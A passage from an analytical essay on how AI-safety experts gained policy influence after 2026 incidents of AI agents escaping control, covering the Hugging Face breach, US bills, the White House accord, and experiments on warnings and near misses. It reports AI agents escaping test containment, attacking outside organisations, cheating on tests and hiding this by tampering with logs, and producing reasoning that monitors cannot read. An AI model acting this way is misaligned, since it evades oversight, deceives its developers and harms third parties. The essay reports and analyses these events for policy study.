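The essay puts more weight on who announced the incident. OpenAI itself called its incident unprecedented, while less prominent security firms reported the Mexican and JadePuffer cases. The dates partly support this explanation, because Hugging Face described the attack on 16 July but the bill and the letters all came after OpenAI's statement on the 21st. The Chinese campaign counts against it. Anthropic announced that campaign itself and it made the front pages, but the urgency was gone within a month. A prominent announcer seems to draw attention to an incident, but doesn't reliably have any further effect.

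It probably also mattered that OpenAI is an American company, so members of Congress and attorneys general had someone to write to. They did not when the culprits were Chinese spies or the victims were Mexican agencies. The earlier incidents, especially Mythos, had also made officials readier to react, and that probably made a difference too. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, told Kahn and Forlini that the breach might not lead to regulation on its own, but that it came after several other "wake-up moments". The five cases differ in many ways, and four of them were chosen to make a point about neglect, so nobody can say how much each factor contributed.

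### Alarm as advertising

Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University, was suspicious of the attention itself in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026), published in the legal magazine Lawfare. She thought OpenAI had described its own failure in a flattering way, by saying that its models were so capable and so determined that they broke out. She called this an apology that "doubles as an advertisement", made while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI even enrolled the victim in its program for trusted security customers. Klonick used the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about its products and so helps to sell them.

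Klonick worried that blaming the breach on a machine that was too powerful would flatter OpenAI and lead to the wrong law, such as a kill switch. She did not suggest that OpenAI had staged the breach, but she thought the evidence pointed to a company that had turned off safeguards and built its containment badly, with no outside oversight and no clear liability. She wanted mandatory incident reports, independent audits of testing, security standards and liability for harm to third parties.

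She was right that official and commercial interests can both favor an alarming account, though such an account can still be true. Her conclusion that the models escaped because "someone left the door open" is less convincing. It describes Anthropic's incidents quite well, because the internet connection was open by mistake. But OpenAI's agents had to find their own way out, and AISI's tests had already shown that frontier models' hacking skills were real.

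Other companies did not follow the pattern either, and their responses were closer to the nuclear industry's reassurances after Three Mile Island. Anthropic described its incidents as more an operational failure than an alignment failure, and stressed that its newest model had stopped once it identified its target as real. The firm that ran Meta's test told Reuters that the case involved no "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". Google thought its incidents did not warrant disclosure.

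The dispute also matters less for policy than one might expect. Covino and colleagues accept the alarming reading and call the breach "a clear warning shot", but they too want standard incident reports and rules that cover models inside the companies that build them. People who think OpenAI was careless could support most of the same bill as people who find its models frightening. They would disagree about the kill switch, which was the first measure to come before Congress.

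### Who had gained authority by the end of August

Security agencies gained the most influence, and they gained it before the breach. The NSA's director now decided which models counted as dangerous enough for special handling, although developers could still refuse to take part. The Commerce Department had shown that it could remove a model from the market within hours. The Kill Switch Act, still a bill, would have given the Department of Homeland Security a similar power on a firmer legal basis.

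Government testers gained standing more than power. Bailey relied on AISI's tests when he wrote to Meg Hillier, chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee, about the danger to banks (Bank of England, *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*). AISI's own incident that summer was awkward for a body whose job is to test such systems safely, though it reported containing the problem within about an hour of discovering it. In the United States, civilian testers lost ground. They work within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to new models before and after release, but under the June order it is one of several bodies that the lead agencies consult.

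The companies lost some freedom over when to release models but kept control of most of the facts. Anthropic had also taken on a semi-official role by working with the government on who could use Mythos. By June it was extending access to about 150 more organizations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

Independent experts were heard, and a few were given access. On 24 July, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) described outsiders asking for basic information, such as how the agents had justified their behavior to themselves. OpenAI promised a technical report and brought in METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study dangerous behavior in AI systems, to assess what had happened. METR published its findings on 26 August. The two nonprofits had more access than outsiders usually get, but they had it because OpenAI had invited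 them. OpenAI answered Rep. Casar's letter on 31 August by referring him to these assessments and to its own publications. Casar replied that the response was insufficient because the company still had not released the logs.

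## Warnings, bills and investigations, September to December 2026

On 8 September, a week after OpenAI answered Casar's letter, researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had worked there and at OpenAI for three years, and he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent.

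Two days later the news site Semafor reported that three senators were negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill: Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and John Thune, the majority leader. LaCasse writes in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that people with knowledge of the talks told Semafor that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill. If they were right, one researcher's warning had done more to get Senate leaders to act in two days than the Hugging Face breach had in seven weeks.

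### A warning that came after incidents

The bill was older than that account suggests. Aides said it built on AI legislation that Thune and Klobuchar had already got through committee in the previous Congress, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that by 14 September the negotiators were discussing a legal duty of care for AI companies, a government power to block unsafe models and an override of state AI laws. They would have had trouble getting that far in six days without earlier work. Coxon probably revived this bill, as the Washington Post's thalidomide story revived Kefauver's.

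No government action on rogue AI agents since July 2026 can refute the claim that experts gain influence only after visible harm, because the public already knew that such agents had done some harm at Hugging Face. This is true even if the breach had little to do with that action. So although Coxon's warning involved no harm itself, the response to it is not a counterexample.

The resignation is more useful as evidence about attention. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) names Geoffrey Hinton and the former OpenAI researchers Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever as insiders who warned of catastrophe before Coxon, and Hinton at least was much better known. They warned before any AI company had admitted that its agents had broken into another company, and Congress passed no law to regulate frontier models. The comparison suggests that the incidents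 made Coxon easier to believe.

This is only one comparison, though, and other things had changed since 2023. The models were far more capable, and an election was two months away. OpenAI was also lobbying for mandatory national safety rules, and emailed congressional offices about them the day after Coxon's posts.

Legislators gave different reasons for wanting to act. Senator Bernie Sanders, who was preparing a bill to pause AI development, stressed that the people building the technology admitted it could threaten humanity. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wanted a vote on their bill for a federal program to evaluate AI systems. They argued that "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about what agents could do (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Senator Adam Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving,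 Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that he had been hearing about the existential threat for years, and he pointed to developers losing control of their agents as an early sign of it.

On 16 September a coalition of campaigners wrote to Senate leaders that the summer's incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts" required a strong response. They asked for mandatory government standards and independent audits. The signatories included the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, and Common Sense Media, which had backed California's stricter chatbot bill. Child-safety groups had gained much more after the chatbot deaths than people who worried about losing control of AI, but this time both were asking for the same measures.

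The incidents probably made legislators more willing to believe a warning, and Coxon's warning then made them hurry. Neither seems to have been enough to produce a law.

### The resistance

President Trump said on 10 September that he was not worried about AI wiping out humanity. Four days later he called the idea a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", and posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president. He added that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. That had been a fair description since June, when his Commerce Department took two Anthropic models off the market. So he objected more to new laws than to government power over AI.

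House Speaker Mike Johnson thought the companies could regulate themselves. "If they want to slow it down, they should," he said, but he warned that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. He signaled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that lasted until after the election. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none had reached the House floor.

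A day after reporting that the Senate bill had momentum, Semafor reported renewed disagreement over how far it should go, in Gold (2026), *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*. One difficulty was the override of state laws, which Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed unless the federal standard was strong. By 16 September the window for action before the election was "essentially shut", according to Everett and Gold (2026), *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, hoped to pass a short bill requiring a kill switch that AI companies, not the government, would control. He told Everett and Gold that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the election and probably for the rest of the year.

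On 29 September, three weeks after Coxon's posts, Cruz and Klobuchar said their talks were at a standstill. Cruz told Everett and Gold that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Whatever part Coxon played in starting the talks, his warning got senators' attention but did not lead to the adoption of any expert's proposal.

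The political view of expertise that Haas described fits these events fairly well. Leaders who already wanted to regulate AI used the warnings, and those who opposed regulation dismissed them. Some Republicans were less sure. Thom Tillis rejected Trump's "hoax" label but wanted the industry to design the rules first. Congress could then put some of them into law.

### The hearing of 30 September

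The day after the talks stalled, Hawley held a Senate subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents. Three of the five witnesses led AI safety nonprofits: Chris Painter of METR, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. The others were Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, and Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a company that protects industrial control systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not attend. The company said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

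Painter could tell the senators what had happened inside OpenAI because METR had investigated it. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in its test. Roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and about 700 helped compromise Hugging Face. The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to hide it, for instance by interfering with logs. Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Painter described the break-in as an offshoot of that larger effort.

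That testimony weakened Klonick's objection that the breach was mainly due to poor containment. Poor containment was partly to blame, but carelessness by OpenAI's staff does not explain why hundreds of agents worked together and hid what they had done.

"These are our warning shots," Hobbhahn told the senators. "Next time, we may not be so lucky." He wanted independent evaluators to test models throughout development, including during internal use, and companies to keep models' written reasoning readable by people. When Senator Ruben Gallego asked how far away models were from communicating in ways humans could no longer clearly interpret, Hobbhahn answered, "Minus 12 months." He said an OpenAI model had produced partly unintelligible reasoning the previous year, and that researchers had no reliable way to monitor it.

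Ohm said that existing negligence and consumer protection law could cover some incidents, but that criminal hacking laws usually require proof of intent, which is hard to apply to a machine. He urged senators to consider strict liability, under which a developer pays for serious damage even if nobody can show that it was careless. Hawley was planning a narrower bill that would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment.

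Gaudette gave an example of how ordinary precautions can still work. During an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, an AI system rapidly tried thousands of password combinations on the control network but failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

The senators disagreed mostly about China. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said China would not pause if the United States did, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, had a similar worry. Gallego doubted this because a government that restricts the internet so severely seemed unlikely to let rogue agents operate unchecked.

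The hearing that followed the Chinese hacking campaign of 2025 covered AI alongside quantum and cloud computing. This time most of the witnesses were safety researchers, and they brought specific proposals. They were clearly being heard more than before, though being heard is still the lowest of the four levels of influence.

### The White House's alternative

Trump and Johnson met AI executives at the White House on 29 September, the day before the hearing. The executives signed a statement of safety commitments that listed "layers of controls and audits", and Trump called the statement "morally binding". He also signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance praised the approach of working with companies instead of regulating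 them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

Days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

On 3 December the task force and the companies set deadlines for four goals of the accord, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes as nonbinding. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. The deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

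Safety researchers had long asked for outside audits, and they got a version of them within five months of the breach. But auditors whom a company chooses and pays have a reason to avoid offending it, and the nonbinding accord doesn't require the company to follow their advice. The nuclear industry's own institute had a similar weakness after Three Mile Island, and AI companies are also racing one another.

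The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's "voluntary" steps since April amount to a de facto licensing system. If so, the people making the decisions work mainly in intelligence, defense and export control, and outsiders cannot tell how much technical advice they take. In September more than two dozen AI safety advocates asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing models, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it.

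### Three bills and the powers they would create

By early December, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

| Bill | Sponsors | Who would test models | Main power over companies |
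| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Independent verification organizations | Blocking dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Independent verification organizations | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, blocked releases and emergency halts |

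The FRONTIER Act had the longest history. Trahan's office dated its summary of the original version 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, so she and her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, must have written most of it beforehand. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), that version would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security to make the rules, receive incident reports, and license the outside organizations that check companies' work.

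The July bill also dealt with a weakness of California's SB 53, which the breach probably did not trigger. It defines a "critical safety incident" as any of the following:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or steals them
- a catastrophic risk materializes and does harm
- the developer loses control of a model
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a planned test and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe

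The essay *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act* points out that only one of these requires harm, and that companies would have 72 hours to report, where an earlier bill allowed 15 days. The loss of control over OpenAI's agents would very likely have counted as reportable. A law like this would give experts information about near misses, so they would not have to wait for damage.

The original bill had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, which cost it support among Democrats and safety advocates. Trahan dropped the override from her revised version, but Obernolte had not signed on to it by early December. The revised bill is stronger but has fewer Republicans behind it, so it may well be further from becoming law than the original.

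The SAFE AI Act would give technical experts the most power. Its government evaluators would test models before companies released them or used them internally, and the secretary of commerce could stop a release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the former US AI Safety Institute, could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues write that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The bill would greatly increase the influence of civilian testers, who had lost some of it to the NSA in June.

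Even then, a politician would make the final decision to block a model, unlike with an ordinary drug application at the FDA. Most of the measures would take 18 months to come into force, but the emergency halts would be available almost immediately.

When the sponsors published an outline on 19 November, Beyer cited "recent AI incidents and the growing chorus of warnings from experts" as reasons for urgency. He also said they were still seeking advice on the text from experts and safety leaders, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The draft SAFE AI Act already included several ideas that experts had proposed, including the embedded evaluations Hobbhahn had asked for and the stricter liability Ohm had asked for. Neither man was necessarily the source, since Schiff was already praising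 independent monitors inside companies in mid-September.

Companies also used the policy window to promote draft bills. In October, a bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers leaked. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought the bill might make it legally harder to keep a dangerous model off the market. He feared that passing it would use up the window and prevent stronger legislation, a danger that Kingdon's account implies.

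The bills became stronger between July and December, whereas under Downs's attention cycle we would expect proposals to shrink as alarm faded. One plausible reason is that new cases kept appearing. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). That fits O'Donovan's finding about accumulated experience. But sponsors are freer to write ambitious bills when they do not expect an early vote, so the strength of a draft is weak evidence of what would pass.

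### California acts first again

While Congress debated, Newsom signed two more AI safety laws, which his office announced on 9 September. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate, by 1 January 2028, independent verification organizations that will assess the risks of new frontier models. AB 1405 sets up a registry of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from selling the audits the law covers.

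Legislators introduced both bills in early 2025, long before the Hugging Face breach, and passed them before Coxon resigned. The summer's incidents may have made the bills easier to sign but cannot have inspired them. Unlike SB 53, these laws give outside experts an official role in judging models, but they still do not include SB 1047's kill switch.

### Australia, the European Union and China

Australia had a more direct grievance than the United States because its own government was the victim. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system, and the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and by November his government was planning tougher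 measures.

The Medicare breach happened before the attack on Hugging Face. If Australians had heard about it in June, they might have regarded it as the first serious incident of the year, but by September it was one of many. The breach shows how much the timing of a company's disclosure can affect the political response, apart from the harm itself.

The European Union, by contrast, had legislated before the incidents. Since 2 August its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In October the Commission reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contained and tested their models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month.

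If the Commission goes ahead, it can demand answers that American legislators had mostly been requesting by letter. Officials already had this power, and the incidents only gave them a reason to use it. But the act may not apply to the stage of development where the trouble began. Some lawyers argue that its research exemption covers tests like the ones in which the agents escaped, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

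In his September post about the "hoax", Trump wrote that President Xi had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in the way of AI. But after a summit that month, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details. In its account of the meeting, China said AI should stay "always under human control".

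According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but neither government put this in a written statement. Within five months of Chernobyl, governments had finished a treaty on reporting accidents. The incident channel has a similar purpose, but the two countries have not published any binding requirement to use it. The talks weaken the argument that China would never accept any limits, but they are poor evidence of expert influence because it is unclear whether safety researchers had any role in them.

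### What the companies did themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their evaluations in the summer while they improved monitoring. Anthropic went further on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had put off the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and alignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he also said that Anthropic would not make new frontier models generally available until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

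Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. If so, a company acted on its experts' concerns without waiting for harm, although the summer's incidents must have been on everyone's mind. Employees were also pressing the company. Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) had reported a week earlier that many staff at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely.

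Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group Kokotajlo leads, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate is probably this low partly because smaller-scale research continued. Like the biologists' pause of 1974, Anthropic's was voluntary and required fairly little sacrifice, but Anthropic was pausing alone.

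### How far experts had got by December

| Event | Date | Response by early December | Highest level of expert influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face breach | Disclosed in July | Letters, a state subpoena, a Senate hearing | Heard |
| Coxon's resignation | 8 September | Bipartisan Senate talks, which stalled in three weeks | Heard |
| Incidents and warnings together | July to December | Three federal bills, none of them law | Consulted |
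| White House accord | 29 September | Company-hired auditors due by 31 December | Proposal partly adopted, without legal force |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed by 9 September | Official role for outside verifiers, to start later | Proposal adopted |
| Breach of Australia's Medicare portal | June, disclosed to the government in September | Tougher measures planned | Unclear |
| EU questions to OpenAI and Anthropic | October | Formal investigations planned | Officials had the power to decide before the incidents |
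| US–China summit in Shenzhen | November | General statements about guardrails | Unclear |
| Anthropic's training delay | Announced 30 November | At least six weeks | None over government |

The strongest legal powers in the table, those of California and the European Union, came from proposals under way before the summer. The responses that began after the breach were hearings, drafts and promises. The theories of agenda setting predict this pattern, but a few months is too short to confirm them.

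An early verdict can also be misleading. By 4 December 2026, four and a half months had passed since OpenAI's disclosure. Kefauver's bill was losing momentum at the same point after the German findings on thalidomide, but it became law about six months later.

So the absence of a federal law is only weak evidence that the incidents will not produce one. The Senate talks also failed partly because they coincided with an election. Democrats take control of Congress in January, which should help the three bills, but Trump can still veto them. If a bill passes with independent testing and the power to block models intact, it will matter a good deal whether Congress gives that power to technical staff or leaves it with political appointees.

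## Experiments and opinion surveys on warnings, near misses and harm

Senators responded faster to Coxon's warning than to those of 2023, but too much else had changed in between to tell how much the incidents contributed. Experiments can separate causes like these. Researchers give one randomly chosen group a warning or an account of an accident, give another group something else to read, and then ask everyone the same questions. If the groups are large, a clear difference in their answers almost certainly comes from what they read. But reading about an accident for a few minutes is very different from living through one, and most participants are members of the public, not officials.

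### What legislators click on

Daniel Schiff, who analyzed the American strategy papers, and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff ran an experiment on state legislators in the United States. In late 2021, they and an AI think tank sent each of the roughly 7,300 legislators one of six emails, chosen at random, according to Schiff and Schiff's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024).

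Some emails contained a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition, or the growing competition between the United States and China. Others provided expert information with fact sheets. The control emails only described the think tank and linked to its website. Each kind of email had two versions, one about economic and geopolitical competition and one about ethics and social effects. The emails also invited legislators to a webinar on AI that December.

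The researchers counted a legislator as engaged if someone clicked on the story or fact sheet, or registered for or attended the webinar. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories raised it by 34 percent, according to the abstract of their paper, *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*. These are relative increases, so if 100 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the control email, about 128 would have responded to expert information and 134 to a story. Schiff and Schiff treat the effects of expert information and stories as equal. The ethical version did as well as the economic one. Legislators in states that had not yet passed laws on AI were more likely to respond.

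A click shows very little influence, less than a seat at a hearing does. An assistant may have clicked, and a legislator who opens a fact sheet may disagree with all of it. The experiment did not measure votes or bills, so it cannot show that legislators defer to experts. It also did not isolate the effect of harm, because a story about Chinese competition has no victim. Still, plain expert information got about as much attention as the stories did, a year before ChatGPT and with no AI disaster in the news. This is weak evidence against the idea that officials won't even listen to experts until someone has been hurt.

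### Why near misses often reassure people

Insulating foam had come off the fuel tank on many space shuttle flights before Columbia broke up in 2003. Those shuttles all landed safely, so managers came to see foam loss as a maintenance problem. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University wanted to know whether people generally react to near misses this way.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that organizations struggle to learn from near misses because they count them as successes. In their first experiment, participants, some of whom worked for NASA, rated a space mission manager whose decisions led to a success, a failure, or a near miss in which only luck had prevented a failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about the same as the successful one, and rated the manager whose mission failed much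 lower.

In a later experiment, Dillon and Tinsley asked participants to decide whether to drive a simulated Mars rover through bad weather. Everyone saw the same data on how often the rover failed, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group felt safer and chose the riskier option more often.

In Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin's *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), participants took more precautions if they saw a near miss as a disaster that had almost happened, and fewer if they saw it as a disaster that had not happened. The researchers call the first kind of near miss "vulnerable" and the second "resilient". For example, if a storm brings down a tree that just misses a house, the owner may conclude that the next tree could hit it (vulnerable) or that the house is in a safe spot (resilient).

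People usually seem to find near misses reassuring. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, a guide for workplace safety professionals, describes the research as "unequivocal" that people are much more likely to be reassured than alarmed by them. It adds that almost no one except safety professionals routinely treats near misses as warnings before anything bad has happened. Temperament also affects how people interpret near misses. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-question test, developed with 298 people, that helps predict a person's interpretation.

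Most of the AI incidents of 2026 had few visible victims, and people can describe each of them either way.

| Incident | "It held" | "It almost failed" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's three test incidents | The newest model stopped once it recognized a real target | The two victims that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing |
| AISI's test | Staff contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it | Agents had already taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations |
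| Attack on the Monterrey water utility | The utility had changed its default passwords | An AI system was trying thousands of passwords on the control network |
| Hugging Face breach | The company found no tampering with its public models | OpenAI apparently had no evidence of the escape until days after the attack ended |

If people react to these incidents as they did to the rover, many will become less worried. The experiments are therefore a reason to doubt that a harmless AI escape will serve as a warning shot, especially if people first hear about it from the company responsible.

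Participants in the rover experiment, however, already knew how often the rover failed, so an earlier near miss gave them no new information about the risk. With AI, nobody knows how often an escaped system will do serious harm, so a harmless escape is evidence about that rate. If someone thinks it equally likely that 10 percent or 50 percent of escapes cause serious harm, her average estimate is 30 percent. After one harmless escape, she should lower it to about 24 percent.

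But the same incident shows that AI systems do escape. If she had expected one escape a year and now expects five, her estimate of harmful escapes should rise from 0.3 a year to about 1.2. So after a near miss, it can be reasonable to worry less about how bad each escape is likely to be and more about the total danger. People who look only at the lack of damage will miss that increase in total danger.

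### Do warnings work without an incident?

Several researchers have tested whether a warning about AI changes minds when nothing has gone wrong. Political scientists in Zurich ran the largest such test I know of.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants who read the headlines about catastrophe believed more strongly that AI could cause one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The effect was weaker on a ten-point scale, and it was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

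They also tested the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, and found no consistent evidence for it. Participants in every group thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe. So warnings make the danger somewhat more believable, but most people still rank it well below present harms.

In May 2024, another team had Americans read a mock news article about AI's risks to jobs, education, privacy and other parts of daily life. Their support for federal regulation was about 0.2 points higher on a seven-point scale than that of people who read only a definition of AI. An equally long article about AI's benefits did not reduce support.

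Warnings seem to persuade newcomers most. In March 2026, Harvard hosted a talk and discussion about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that predicts human extinction from AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median attendee put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50 percent beforehand and 70 percent afterward. Of the people who knew little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20 percent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. These results are weak evidence about anyone else because only 89 people answered both surveys, they had chosen to attend, and there was no control group.

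*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a similar result from a test in which AI experts read articles about AI safety. The experts mostly liked the articles and became slightly more concerned, but the change in concern was too small to distinguish from chance. If familiarity makes people harder to persuade, warnings will become less persuasive as the public hears more about AI.

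None of these experiments measured whether people want experts to decide. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came closer by asking people to choose between pairs of proposed regulations. The proposals differed in their aim (strengthening safety or innovation), their scope (national or international), and who had developed them (government authorities or technology firms). No proposal came from independent scientists, so the answers cannot show how much authority the public would give them.

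### Does an incident persuade people more?

The most direct comparison between a warning and an incident comes from focus groups that the research firm Engagious held in July and August 2026. Conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script on AI risk. The first script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

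In August, Engagious replaced those warnings with the story of the Hugging Face breach. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says the later risks no longer seemed like implausible scaremongering. The firm had not expected to need an example of actual harm.

This supports the view that harm makes experts easier to believe, but it is far from a controlled experiment. The firm gives no scores, and it also changed other parts of the script. For example, the second version admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction and dropped a weak argument that AI makes people dumber. The warnings that were replaced also came from men who run AI companies, so the comparison does not show how well a warning from an independent scientist would have worked.

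Most focus group participants had not heard of the breach, weeks after it had led to a bill and several angry letters from officials. In the first round, participants supported the proposed rules, which included incident reports and a kill switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The incident changed their beliefs about the distant danger of catastrophe more than it changed which policies they would accept.

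Messages about harm that people can picture in their own families may be more useful to campaigners than a warning or a hacking story. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each round, respondents saw four messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst.

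This method only ranks messages, so one theme has to finish last even if all of them persuade people. Each theme also had just three messages, so one badly worded message could pull down its score, as happened with mental health. Several of the researchers also work for groups that campaign on AI. However, they found a similar pattern in internet searches, which respondents' politeness cannot affect. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the famous warnings of 2023, and searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until the press covered suicides linked to chatbots in August 2025.

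### Imagining harm that has not happened

If people need to experience harm before they take it seriously, imagining it might be a substitute. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write a story about a disaster in their own lives. One experiment, with 1,007 people, used a story about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist after cuts to science funding. The other, with 894 people, used a story about a cyberattack on satellites. Some participants instead read an expert's story on the same subject, and others used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

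The table gives the effects in standard deviations. An effect of 0.5 would move an average person past roughly 69 percent of the comparison group.

| Subject | Compared with | How close the risk felt | Support for the policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science funding | Reading an expert's story | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Science funding | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite attack | Reading an expert's story | 0.38 | 0.54 |
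| Satellite attack | Unrelated writing | 0.90 | 0.67 |

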